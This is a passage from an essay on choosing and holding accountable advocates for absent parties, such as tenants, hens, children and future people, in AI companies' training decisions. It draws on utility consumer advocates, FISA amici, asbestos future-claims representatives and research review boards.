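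With this correction, advocates lowered the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points on average. For an average company in 2007, that was worth $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent of its operating income. A typical advocate's office cost only $1–2 million a year.

States may have created advocates when they were becoming friendlier to consumers in general, in which case returns might have fallen anyway. To test this, the researchers used whether a state had an ombudsman to predict whether it had an advocate, since ombudsmen take no part in rate reviews and so shouldn't themselves affect electricity prices. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. However, the researchers expected the two offices to go together because both reflect sympathy for consumers, and the test is weaker if that sympathy also influences a commission directly, as it could.

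Households gained about $6 a year from the lower return and about $42 a year because commissions in states with advocates set lower rates for them relative to businesses. The $42 figure is shaky because it depends on just three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007. If it is right, most of the households' gain came from other customers, although advocates usually have a mandate to represent all customers. A preference utilitarian would want to know whether the $42 mattered more to the households than to whoever paid it, which might include a corner shop. The housing lawyer could also help one group at another's expense if she won gentler letters for existing tenants and landlords responded by demanding larger deposits from new ones.

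Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016) argue in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* that companies invest more in building support for their own side as opposition at hearings grows. Advocates surveyed by Katz and Schneider (2023) described working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as essential to their work, alongside the traditional rate review. Because some arguments move to these other venues, an advocate who attended only the formal hearing could arrive after everyone else had reached an agreement.

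Still, these offices have lasted better than Israel's and Hungary's offices for future generations. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its consumer advocate. This may be because a consumer advocate can't delay legislation, and the people she helps can vote. Her office may also outlast the politicians who created it, which seems to have been part of the purpose. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were less sure of re-election, especially advocates who represented only households. Similarly, an AI company whose present managers care about tenants could create an advocate for them in case later managers don't.

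### Lawyers for people under surveillance

Tenants and electricity customers can follow what an advocate does for them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, however, meets in secret to decide whether American agencies may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. The government's lawyers attend, but the people it wants to watch can't, because telling them about the surveillance would defeat its purpose.

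Under a 2015 law, the court must appoint an outside lawyer as *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. A 2024 law set a similar rule for reviews of Section 702, a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies.

The court rarely appoints these lawyers. In 2024 it received 352 applications, not counting those under Section 702, and the surveillance courts appointed five people a total of seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Judges modified 72 orders and partly denied another 15 applications, so they must often have challenged the government's requests without an outside lawyer. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the lawyers changed any outcome.

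It makes sense to use advocates mainly for general rules. Under Section 702, the court approves a set of procedures for a year at a time and doesn't examine each target. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reported about 349,823 targets in 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). One good argument at the annual review could affect all of them. The approval can also outlast the law behind it. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but agencies have continued to collect messages under an approval from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

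These lawyers are in a weaker position than consumer advocates. They have no client to consult and no right to appeal, and the court can choose which question they address. In a case decided in March 2025, for example, the court asked them how the government's reading of the law in a separate drug-trafficking application would affect the procedures under review (ODNI).

The people under surveillance can hardly ever judge how well a lawyer argued for them. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain information from foreign intelligence surveillance. Most targets live abroad and would never face an American court, but few will ever learn that they were targets. The public may not learn much either. In March 2026 a FISA court judge found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter searches for information about people in contact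 with targets. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed the 13 September legal deadline for publishing the opinion and still hadn't released it later that month.

### Where each would fit in training

A public advocate is most useful before training, when the company writes its principles and instructions to raters. An ombudsman is most useful after release, when people have received real letters. The company can then use the ombudsman's cases in the next round of training.

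| Stage | Who takes part | What happens in the landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing principles and instructions for raters | Public advocate | She argues that any letter asking a tenant to leave must state the legal notice period |
| Deciding on a new kind of use | Outside lawyer, appointed for that question | He argues against letting the assistant negotiate rent with tenants by itself |
| Testing before release | Public advocate | She presents evidence that tenants misread the new model's letters |
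| Use by the public | Ombudsman | She investigates the tenant's complaint and checks a sample of other letters |
| Next round of training | Ombudsman and training team | The team trains on some of her cases, tests on others and publishes a reply |

The outside lawyer would also be a good advocate for the cat and the people of 2090, because he would be used to arguing without instructions. He would be less useful to tenants, who can give them.

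The advocate's role is harder to copy than the ombudsman's. In a rate review, the electricity company makes a proposal and a separate commission decides, but at an AI company, the people who propose a principle usually work for the people who approve it. The housing lawyer could bring excellent evidence and still lose to a manager who wants to release the model on schedule. She needs a panel that doesn't answer to the training team and must explain its decisions in writing.

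Suppose the company proposes that letters may be as firm as the landlord likes if they contain no false statements. The lawyer shows the panel that 60 of 200 tenants who read one truthful letter thought they had to leave by the date in its first line. A landlords' association replies that vague letters lead to unpaid rent, which is a fair point. The panel might decide that a letter must state the notice period but needn't promise a date for repairs.

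If the training team knew this hearing was coming, it might correct the letters in advance, as Fremeth and colleagues expect electricity companies to control their costs more carefully when an advocate may challenge them. It might also try to avoid the hearing, as electricity companies do by putting off rate reviews. An AI company could, for example, describe a new model as a minor update. The rules should therefore specify which changes require a hearing, and the training team shouldn't decide whether a change counts.

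## How would advocates be chosen?

Before holding a hearing, such as one about landlords' letters, the company has to decide which absent parties get an advocate and who each advocate will be. It could get either choice wrong. It could appoint a brilliant housing lawyer for tenants but leave hens without an advocate, or it could give hens an advocate but choose a poultry executive, whose business interests may conflict with theirs.

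### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who should have a say in a decision the *boundary problem*. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide* (2024), describes three main answers, which give a say to everyone the decision affects, to everyone subject to it, or to people who share a nationality, society or culture. Only the first helps the tenant, because the AI company has no power over her and the damp is unrelated to whether she and the landlord share a culture.

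But almost any decision affects almost everyone a little. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), argued that the principle has a more basic problem. Who is affected depends on which option wins, but someone has to choose the voters before the vote. The voters should therefore include everyone whom any of the options would affect. The options also depend on who draws up the agenda, so Goodin concluded that the principle gives a say to anyone who might be affected by any decision on any possible agenda, which is more or less everybody.

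Who is affected by an AI company's decision depends on which options it considers. If the company discusses only the tone of eviction letters, the decision mainly affects tenants and landlords, but if someone proposes that the assistant refuse to write the letters at all, the decision also affects the banks that lend to landlords.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if people get a say because of their interests, there is no obvious reason to give everyone an equal say. A preference utilitarian would agree, since a tenant who may lose her home has far more at stake in a letter than a neighbour who may lose a parking space.

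A company can make the problem smaller by limiting what a panel decides. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that theorists should settle together who decides, where the decision applies, and which issues are open. If a panel deals only with the assistant's letters to tenants, the list of affected parties is fairly short. But whoever limits the agenda can also exclude people. A company that confined the panel to letters would leave out people looking for a flat, who lose money when the assistant advises landlords on rents.

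### Which parties should get a seat?

Advocates cost money and large panels are unwieldy, so even a short list of parties to represent needs cutting. Three criteria seem reasonable for choosing among them: how much harm the party could suffer, whether it is unable to speak for itself, and whether anyone else already protects it.

Suppose farmers ask an assistant how many hens they can keep in a shed. The hens' advocate wants the assistant to recommend more space, and a farmers' union replies that this would put small farms out of business. Both sides have a lot to lose, but only the farmers can speak for themselves. They have a union, and some of them rate the assistant's answers. The main federal animal welfare law in the United States doesn't cover animals raised for food. So the hens should get an advocate, and the farmers should have a right to reply.

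The same tests would leave some absent parties without an advocate. The people of 2090 can't speak and have few protectors, but a letter about this year's rent will hardly affect them. They need an advocate much more when a company decides how its assistant should advise on power stations. A tenant usually looks after their own cat. The toddler has a parent, but their interests can differ. If the parent accepts £2,000 to leave, the parent gets the money and the child has to move, so the child may need a separate advocate.

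Groups also overlap. A disabled mother who rents a flat is a tenant, a parent, a woman and a disabled person, and a company that gave each of these groups a seat would represent her four times. The company would do better to define groups by how the assistant affects them, such as people who receive letters it writes and people who pay rents it recommends.

### Five ways to choose an advocate

| Who or what chooses | What this secures | What it risks |
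|---|---|---|
| The developer | Speed, and a company that has agreed to listen | The advocate owes her job to the people she should challenge |
| A court or public body | Independence from the developer, and legal standing | The body may know little about AI or have its own interest in the outcome |
| Organisations close to the group | Knowledge, and allies who would protest if the company ignored her | The organisation may favour its members or donors over everyone else |
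| Election | Legitimacy, because the group itself chose her | It needs a list of voters, and few of them may vote |
| Lot | Nobody can pick a friend | The people drawn may lack the skill to argue, and a small draw may be unlucky |

Appointment by a public body doesn't guarantee that an advocate will be independent. In India, for example, a court chose river guardians from among officials of the state whose conduct was at issue. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters by election or lot, but those methods don't help toddlers, hens or people living in 2090.

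Choosing tenant advocates by lot is attractive because Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are selected randomly or representatively. But Chasalow and Levy point out that random samples are fair only on average. If one tenant in five lives in a damp flat, a random draw of five tenants will include none of them about a third of the time. The organisers could reserve a place for a tenant with a damp flat and fill it by lot too, which statisticians call stratification.

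No single organization can do everything that choosing advocates requires, so a sensible procedure would divide the work among several. A tenants' union, for example, knows which lawyers are good, a public body can check that those lawyers have no ties to the AI company, and only the company can promise to act on what they say.

### Speaking for people who are not yet ill

American bankruptcy courts have appointed advocates for unknown future claimants since the 1980s. Asbestos can take decades to make somebody ill, so a bankrupt company that sold it may owe money to people who don't yet know they were harmed.

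Johns-Manville, once the dominant American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It set up a trust to pay present and future victims, and a court order stopped them from suing the company itself. Congress wrote this arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code in 1994.

Current and future victims are paid from the same trust but want different things, as Krause (2022) explained for a federal appeals court in *In re Imerys Talc America, Inc*. People who are ill now want quick payments, and they lose little if the trust also pays some fraudulent claims, because they will probably get their money before it runs out. People who fall ill in twenty years need the trust to check claims strictly so that something is left for them. Congress therefore required the bankruptcy court to appoint a legal representative for future claimants. The representative takes part in negotiating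 the plan and can object to unfair terms, but Congress didn't specify how the court should choose this person.

Usually the bankrupt company proposes the representative. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, attacked this custom in *In re Fairbanks Co.* (Bonapfel, 2019), a case about a small valve manufacturer in Georgia. He complained that the company was handpicking its adversary. He added that the same law firms appear in case after case, so a representative who wants their support next time has a reason to "go along to get along".

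Bonapfel, the bankruptcy judge, largely accepted the argument about procedure. He ruled that anyone with an interest in the case could nominate a candidate and that the company's choice deserved no deference. The Trustee nominated three rivals to the company's candidate, James Patton, and the judge heard evidence from all four. He thought any of them could do the job, but he appointed Patton because Patton had done it in five other cases and would probably cost less overall despite his high hourly rate.

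The judge was confident that future claimants would have hired Patton themselves, but nobody can check that. His reasoning also shows why an open contest may change little. If advocates are chosen for their experience, and companies choose who gets that experience, the companies' favourites will tend to win even when the judge is fair.

### The Imerys appeal

Patton was also the candidate in the case that set the present standard in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware and New Jersey. Imerys, a talc supplier, faced more than 14,000 claimants. In late 2018, before filing for bankruptcy, it hired Patton to represent future claimants in negotiations. Imerys paid him, although under his contract he owed loyalty only to the claimants. After filing, it asked the court to appoint him.

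Some of Imerys's insurers objected that this earlier work made him less independent. The bankruptcy judge, Laurie Silverstein, was more worried that Patton's law firm was representing insurers in a separate dispute over asbestos coverage. Imerys's insurers would want to pay future claimants as little as possible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted that the firm had also advertised on its website for people with talc injuries. Such present claimants compete with future claimants.

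Silverstein asked for more information before deciding. She learned that Patton had never worked on the insurers' case, that his firm had put an "ethical wall" between the two teams, and that it had billed nothing for that case since 2018. The two insurers had also agreed in advance not to object to the firm's bankruptcy work. Future claimants had made no such agreement, so she still had to consider whether the connection would harm them. She decided it wouldn't and appointed Patton.

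The appeals court upheld the appointment in June 2022. Many courts in the region had asked only whether a candidate was "disinterested", meaning roughly that he had no stake in the bankruptcy that conflicted with anyone else's. Krause held that this wasn't enough, because a representative of future claimants has to take their side, while an accountant who works for everyone in a bankruptcy should be neutral. The representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to future claimants, and be able to argue for them effectively.

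Krause refused, however, to disqualify people automatically for a conflict of interest. She asked how serious the conflict was and whether it mattered to the claimants. One of her reasons was that the pool of candidates is small. On a 2010 list of 29 large trusts, some still only proposed, seven people each served at least two. An AI company would have the same difficulty, because few people know both how reward models work and what hens need.

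The ruling left the procedure to each judge. In 2019 a New Jersey judge had decided that a court didn't have to consider anyone but the company's candidate, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The appeals court rejected his test for candidates but didn't require judges to compare several, so they can apparently still consider just one. Judges have continued to choose companies' candidates. In 2023 one approved the candidate proposed by Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, another former talc supplier, over the objections of the US Trustee and a committee of talc claimants (Law360's *Talc Debtor's Nominee For FCR Approved By Bankruptcy Court* (2023)).

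Bad choices are also hard to overturn. Future claimants don't yet know they will have claims, and Krause held that four of the six insurers couldn't appeal because Patton's appointment didn't harm their own property or rights. In January 2026 a federal judge in Virginia dismissed a similar appeal by insurers in another case, according to Mealey's *No Standing For Insurers To Challenge FCR In Hopeman Chapter 11 Case* (2026). Such limits have a good reason, since Krause suspected Imerys's insurers of objecting mainly to cause delay, but they mean that a great deal depends on the first judge.

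Silverstein has since made two useful decisions about the job. In 2020 she rejected a bill of more than $232,000 from Patton's firm for its work on getting him appointed, because that work had served him and not the claimants. She told future candidates to file a CV and a full list of their connections, and said the process shouldn't be so expensive that it deters capable people (Jones, 2020, *Judge Silverstein Denies Professional Fees of Future Claims Representative*). In 2025 she refused to let Patton represent the future claimants of Imerys's Italian company as well (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Imerys Italy Unit's Future Rep Denied by Bankruptcy Judge*), because the two companies were distinct and their claimants might compete for money.

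### Prisoners and foster children in research

American rules on medical and behavioural research are more specific about who may serve. A committee called an institutional review board normally has to approve a study on people before it begins. If the federal health department (HHS) funds a study involving prisoners, at least one board member must be a prisoner or a "prisoner representative" with suitable experience. *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires that most of the members who are not prisoners have no connection with the prison apart from serving on the board.

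Guidance from HHS (2003) suggests that a board reviewing research on prisoners look first for a current or former prisoner to serve as the prisoner representative. If the board can't find one, it should choose somebody who knows prison conditions well from the prisoner's point of view. A warden may know the conditions well, but not from that point of view. The representative helps review later changes to the study as well as the initial proposal. If a participant is imprisoned during a study, researchers must normally stop working with that person until a board with a prisoner representative has reviewed the study.

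The Code of Federal Regulations' *Wards* requires an advocate for each child in the care of the state or another institution, such as a foster child, when a study carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. The advocate serves in addition to the child's guardian, and one person may act for several children. Advocates need relevant experience and must agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part. They may sit on the review board but can't have any other connection with the study, the researchers or the organisation that has charge of the child. This is stricter than the rule for prisoner representatives, which doesn't expressly exclude people who work at the prison.

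A strict rule about who may serve as an advocate doesn't help if nobody appoints one. In 2005 the Associated Press investigated trials of AIDS drugs on foster children, most of them run in the 1990s, and found that researchers had often promised advocates but not provided them. New York City required an advocate for every foster child in these trials but could find records of one for only 142 of 465 children. Illinois officials believed that none of the nearly 200 foster children in trials there had an advocate (CBS News' *AIDS Drugs Tested On Foster Kids*).

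Federal law may not have required advocates in many of these trials. Researchers often concluded that the drugs would benefit the children directly, which exempted the trials from the rule. They may well have been right, since the children got treatment they couldn't have had otherwise, and Illinois credited the trials with a fall in deaths. A later report by the Vera Institute of Justice found that no foster child in New York had died because of the trials, according to KFF Health News' *No Foster Children Died From Participation in New York HIV Drug Trials*. But researchers and their review boards were deciding whether their own studies needed an outside advocate. A training team that could decide whether its own model needed a tenants' advocate would probably also find good reasons not to have one.

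### A selection plan for an AI panel

Suppose an AI company wants advocates to advise on everything its assistant does about renting, from writing letters to suggesting rents. It could start with an appointing board of three. The company would choose one member, a public body such as a housing ombudsman would choose another, and those two would agree on a chair. The board would decide which parties need an advocate and publish its reasons. It would decide again whenever the assistant was put to a new use, such as negotiating with tenants on its own.

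Anyone could then nominate candidates, including the company, whose nominees would get no special treatment. The board would interview at least three people for each expert seat. Candidates would send a CV, a list of connections and two pages on how they would do the job, so that they could apply without a law firm's help. The company couldn't hire anybody to negotiate for tenants before the board had chosen.

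| Party | Advocates | How the board finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | A housing lawyer and two tenants | Tenants' organisations nominate lawyers; the board draws the tenants by lot, with one place for somebody waiting for repairs |
| People looking for a flat | A housing economist | Open nominations |
| Young children in rented homes | A paediatrician and a children's lawyer | A medical college and a children's charity each nominate candidates |

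Children would get two advocates, a doctor and a lawyer, because a toddler can't correct an advocate who is wrong about what she needs. If the two disagree, the board would at least know that one of them is guessing. Landlords wouldn't get a seat, since many of them use the assistant and can rate it, but their association could reply to anything the advocates proposed.

Each candidate's list would cover five years of jobs, clients, grants and shares. The board would publish it and give anyone three weeks to object, which is longer than the bankruptcy courts allow for appeals. A current job with the company or a competitor, or money from either, would rule a candidate out. For anything else, the board could follow Krause and ask whether the connection would weaken the advocate's case. The housing lawyer could serve if her firm once defended a landlord in a dispute about a car park, but she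 shouldn't if it is now defending one over damp. Nobody could speak for two parties whose interests might conflict, so she couldn't also represent the children.

The company would provide the money for the whole term at the start. The board would pay every advocate, including the two tenants, the same daily rate, whether or not the company took their advice. It wouldn't pay candidates for campaigning.

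Advocates would serve a single four-year term, and only the board could remove them early. They also couldn't work for the company for two years afterwards. These rules should reduce the temptation to please the company, though an advocate might still hope for a seat at another developer. Limiting advocates to one term also loses experience, which Bonapfel valued highly, but replacing half of them every two years would keep some people who know how the training works.

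The board should also set how much weight each party gets. If the company set the weights, it could appoint excellent advocates and give them almost none, and advocates could exaggerate their party's importance as well as its losses. A party's weight shouldn't depend on how many advocates it has, or the tenants would gain influence whenever the board appointed another advocate for them.

A preference utilitarian would start by counting the people each letter affects. Suppose a sample shows that the average letter affects one landlord, 1.5 adult tenants and half a young child. Counting them equally gives the landlord 33 per cent of the weight, the adult tenants 50 per cent and the children 17 per cent. The advocates would then estimate how much each person gains or loses. If a curt letter benefits the landlord by 2 units and harms each adult tenant by 5, the adult tenants lose 7.5 units in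 total, before counting the child, so the letter that gives a repair date is clearly better. The company might refuse to count tenants equally with its customers, but it would have to say so publicly.

Counting works less well on a panel about farming. One shed may hold 20,000 hens, and nobody knows how strong a hen's preferences are compared with a farmer's. The board could instead set a minimum standard, such as an amount of space below which the assistant won't recommend keeping hens. Then it wouldn't have to decide how many hens equal one farmer, but it would still have to decide how bad a hen's life is allowed to be.

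## How would advocates be held accountable?

Suppose the board appoints the housing lawyer, and after a year she becomes less critical of the training team because she has come to like its members. Tenants can't remove her the way voters can remove a member of parliament, and most of them will never hear that she speaks for them. The toddler couldn't follow her arguments, and the people of 2090 won't be able to object until long after the training is over.

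In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) describe accountability as a right to hold somebody to a standard, judge whether she has met it, and penalise her if she hasn't. They distinguish the view that this right belongs to the people her actions affect from the view that it belongs to whoever entrusted her with power. In an election these are mostly the same people, but in the lawyer's case they aren't. The board that appointed her can dismiss her, but the letters go to the tenants, who can't.

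The board may also find it hard to tell how well she is doing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses three information problems from the economics of delegation to explain how AI systems go wrong, and they apply at least as well to a human advocate. The board can't see how hard she argues in a closed meeting. Before hiring her, it can't fully judge her ability. Even if everyone in the meeting knows she argued badly, an outsider such as a court may be unable to verify it. LaCroix points out that information gaps like these can cause problems even when both sides want the same thing, so an honest, hard-working advocate could fail tenants for years before anybody noticed.

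Penalties based on poor information can make matters worse. The legal scholars Stephenson and Gersen use the term "over-accountability" for cases in which badly informed citizens reward an official for bad actions. If the board judged the lawyer by how many objections she made, she would have a reason to object to harmless letters, and if it cared most about pleasant meetings, she would have a reason to let harmful ones through.

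### Surrogate accountability

If tenants can't penalise the lawyer, somebody else might do it for them. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this *surrogate accountability* in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). Weak people can't punish powerful ones, and Rubenstein doesn't expect inequality to disappear soon, so she looks for a second-best solution. A surrogate can set the standard, find out what happened or impose the penalty. For example, shoppers who boycott a clothing company for mistreating workers abroad impose a penalty that the workers can't.

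When the lawyer holds the AI company to account on tenants' behalf, she is acting as their surrogate, so they need another surrogate to watch her. This could be a tenants' union that can ask the board to remove her. The union's members can hold it to account by voting, which gives some tenants a say in the end. Hens have no similar way to check the humans who act for them, however many humans check one another's work.

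Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the ordinary kind, and the boycott suggests one reason. If the clothing company responds by closing the factory, the workers lose their jobs but the shoppers lose nothing. Surrogates also have some advantages. A union can pay someone to read 500 letters, which few tenants have time to do. And the people of 2090 can't hold anyone to account in the ordinary way, so without a surrogate, nobody would check their advocate.

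### Who accepts the advocate's claim?

Michael Saward, another political theorist, treats representation in *The Representative Claim* (2010) as a claim that somebody makes to an audience. When the lawyer tells the training team that tenants need a date for repairs, she claims to speak for tenants and also presents a picture of them, perhaps as anxious families. For Saward, the claim is democratically legitimate if the people it is about accept it, in conditions where they can judge it freely.

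Saward's test is useful for the lawyer because the training team's acceptance means little. The team might welcome her because she asks for so little. The company could instead tell a few hundred tenants who she is and what she has argued, and ask whether they want her to continue. But the cat will never accept or reject anyone's claim, so either every advocate for animals fails the test, or humans have to decide on the animals' behalf, which brings back the problem with surrogates.

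Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018) defends some unelected representatives. People can support or restrain such representatives by joining or leaving their organisations, giving money, or contradicting them in public. Montanaro worries that the people with these powers may not be the people affected. Oxfam's donors can stop giving, for example, but a farmer who gets bad advice from Oxfam has no donation to withdraw. An animal charity that lobbies AI companies also depends on donors, who may care more about dogs than about hens.

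Someone can also become a representative without trying. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that this happens when an audience treats a person as speaking for a group. After Booker T. Washington's speech in Atlanta in 1895, many white Americans treated him as speaking for Black Americans, although Black Americans had not elected him. Salkin thinks such people acquire duties because audiences give them power over others. They should consult the group, tell it what they are saying in its name and welcome its criticism. When dealing with outsiders, they should also avoid adding to the injustice the group already suffers.

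A tenant the board drew by lot might find herself in this position. She joined the panel to describe her own damp flat, but after a few meetings an engineer asks her what tenants think about deposits. On Salkin's view, she should find out or say that she speaks only for herself. She might face no penalty if she does neither, which is a weakness of relying on duties. But an advocate can have duties towards those who could never enforce them. The hens' advocate can't consult hens, but she can avoid overstating what she knows about them and listen to people who study them.

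A preference utilitarian would value accountability mainly for its results. An advocate whom nobody could remove would be acceptable if she reliably made the letters better for everyone they affect, but without some check, nobody would know whether she did. A preference utilitarian would also count the wish of many tenants to have a say in who speaks for them.

### Alcoff's objection

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Martín Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners interpret what is said and whether they believe it. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they often reinforce the idea that the others can't speak for themselves. This objection applies even if the company and the advocate mean well, whereas the objection that companies will hire advocates to avoid asking people assumes that the company wants to save money.

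One of Alcoff's examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books made it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed. The housing lawyer could also make it harder for tenants to be heard. After two years the engineers may quote her whenever they discuss tenants, and see a tenant who disagrees with her as an exception.

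Alcoff accepts speaking for others in some cases, because staying silent can mean abandoning people who need help, and it can be a way for the privileged to avoid criticism. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak and how their own position shapes what they say, to take responsibility for what they say, and to look at its effects. Where possible, she prefers speaking with people to speaking for them. The lawyer could take a tenant to the meeting and let the tenant answer first.

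An advocate for the people of 2090 can't drown them out, since they don't exist yet, but she can drown out other people's ideas about what that future generation will want. Her picture of them may also last longer than a picture of living people would, because none of them can correct it.

A company could check whether the lawyer is silencing tenants by counting the tenants' comments that the training team received and answered in the year before she arrived and the year after. If the number fell from 300 to 40, she would have become a gatekeeper, even if all her recommendations were good.

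### Tools, and where they fail

The lawyer could publish a short reason for each recommendation, such as "Twelve of the 20 tenants I asked had to arrange childcare before a repair." A union could then say that she had asked the wrong tenants. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, argues that legal checks and public reasoning can't wholly replace the "arbitrary" power that voters have over officials in a democracy. He was writing about international institutions, but his point applies here too. Voters don't have to explain why they have lost confidence in somebody. A tenant who feels that the lawyer doesn't understand people like her, but can't say exactly why, can do little in a system that responds only to reasons.

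A duty of loyalty would forbid the lawyer to trade tenants' interests for her own advantage, for example by staying quiet about repairs in the hope of a job. Somebody must be able to enforce that duty. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, lets a court appoint a person to enforce a trust for a pet. A company could similarly name an enforcer for each absent party in the advocate's contract. But the enforcer would catch an advocate who took a bribe much more easily than one who sincerely misunderstood the party's interests.

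Fixed terms limit the damage a bad advocate can do, and because they require nothing from those represented, they protect hens as well as tenants. But if the lawyer can serve only one term, the board can't reward good work with a second term, so it needs enough information to judge when to remove the lawyer early.

A right of reply would let tenants read the lawyer's advice and add their disagreements before the company acted. Their replies should not be limited to the options she has chosen. If she has asked for gentler wording, tenants should be able to reply that they care more about deposits. Delgado and colleagues note that researchers call a process "pseudo-participation" when people can only pick from a list that somebody else drew up. Animals and future people cannot use this right. The board could ask a second advocate to reply to the first on their behalf, but that would add another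 guess rather than an answer from those concerned.

Besides putting pressure on the company, its duty to answer would help the board decide whom to blame when problems persist. If the letters are still bad after a year, the lawyer may never have raised the problem, or she may have raised it six times and been turned down. A public list of her recommendations and the company's answers would show the board which happened.

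| Tool | Tenants | Hens or a cat | The people of 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Tenants can contradict them | Scientists can check claims about health and behaviour | Experts can check the assumptions but not the outcome |
| Duty of loyalty | Tenants or their union can enforce it | Works if somebody names an enforcer | Works if somebody names an enforcer |
| Fixed terms | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
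| Outside review | Can measure accuracy | Can check parts of the argument | Can check little beyond effort and consistency |
| Right of reply | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Developer's duty to answer | Tenants can judge the answer | Only other humans can judge it | Only other humans can judge it while it still matters |

### An audit of 200 letters

Reviewers can test a lawyer who serves as the tenants' advocate. Suppose they take 200 of the assistant's letters, show each to ten tenants, and count a letter as harmful if most of the ten object to it. The tenants judge 80 letters harmful. The lawyer and a group of ordinary raters then flag the letters they think are harmful, without seeing the tenants' answers.

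| | Letters flagged | Flags that match the tenants' judgment | Harmful letters missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing lawyer | 100 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 64% |
| Ordinary raters | 50 | 35 | 45 | 44% | 70% |

*Recall* is the share of the harmful letters that a judge flagged, which was 64 out of 80 for the lawyer. *Precision* is the share of a judge's flags that were right, which was 64 out of 100 for her. The lawyer missed 29 fewer harmful letters than the raters and raised 21 more false alarms, so she is the better judge unless a false alarm does more than about 1.4 times as much damage as a missed letter. Overall agreement with the tenants would hide this difference almost completely, because the lawyer agreed with them on 148 letters and the raters did on 140.

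The lawyer may have caught more harmful letters only because she flagged more letters. If the raters had flagged another 50 at random, they would have caught about 15 more harmful ones, for a total of 50. The lawyer caught 64, so she probably knows something they don't. A fairer test would have the lawyer and the raters each pick the 100 worst letters. The gap in recall is much too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the six-point gap in precision could easily be.

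The audit doesn't show how often the lawyer's flags would be right in everyday use, because that depends on how common harmful letters are. In the sample they make up 40 per cent. Suppose they make up 4 per cent of all letters, and she still catches 80 per cent of them while flagging 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 letters, she would flag 32 harmful and 288 harmless ones, so one flag in ten would be right. About one in eight of the raters' flags would be right. Her flags would still be a good reason to look at a letter again, but the company shouldn't train on them unchecked.

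She may also have been right about some of her 36 false alarms. The tenants may have liked a letter because it offered them £2,000 to leave, or not noticed that a notice period was wrong. The reviewers could show the 36 letters to new tenants, along with her reasons and the landlord's side. If these tenants judged 20 of them harmful, she would have noticed harm that the first group missed, rather than misunderstood the tenants. If they judged none harmful, the board should ask her whose interests she has been defending.

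An advocate who knew that the board looked only at recall could flag all 200 letters and score 100 per cent. Her precision would fall to 40 per cent, so the reviewers should report both figures. They should also choose the letters themselves and keep them secret until the test.

The reviewers could count the flags an advocate raised for the people of 2090, but they couldn't fill in any of the other columns. A second advocate's agreement wouldn't show that the first was right, because outsiders can agree and still be wrong, as they were about which comments would offend Democrats. The lawyer's 80 per cent in the tenants' audit wouldn't show how well she spoke for the people of 2090 either, since she could know one group well without knowing the other.

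The reviewers could still check parts of her work. They could show her the same letter twice, a month apart, and see whether she gave the same verdict. They could ask a building scientist whether the repair she wants would last until 2090. With hens, they could compare her claims about space with experiments in which hens choose between cages. A bad result would be a good reason to replace her, but she could pass every check and still be wrong, because passing would only show that she is careful.

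### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has trustees who are meant to look beyond its shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that it balances these responsibly. A tenant who gets a misleading letter is arguably "materially affected", and "humanity" presumably includes people living in 2090 but not animals such as hens.

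The trustees should have no financial interest in the company, and the filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the expertise they should bring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five seats were filled in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them has the job of speaking for a particular absent party.

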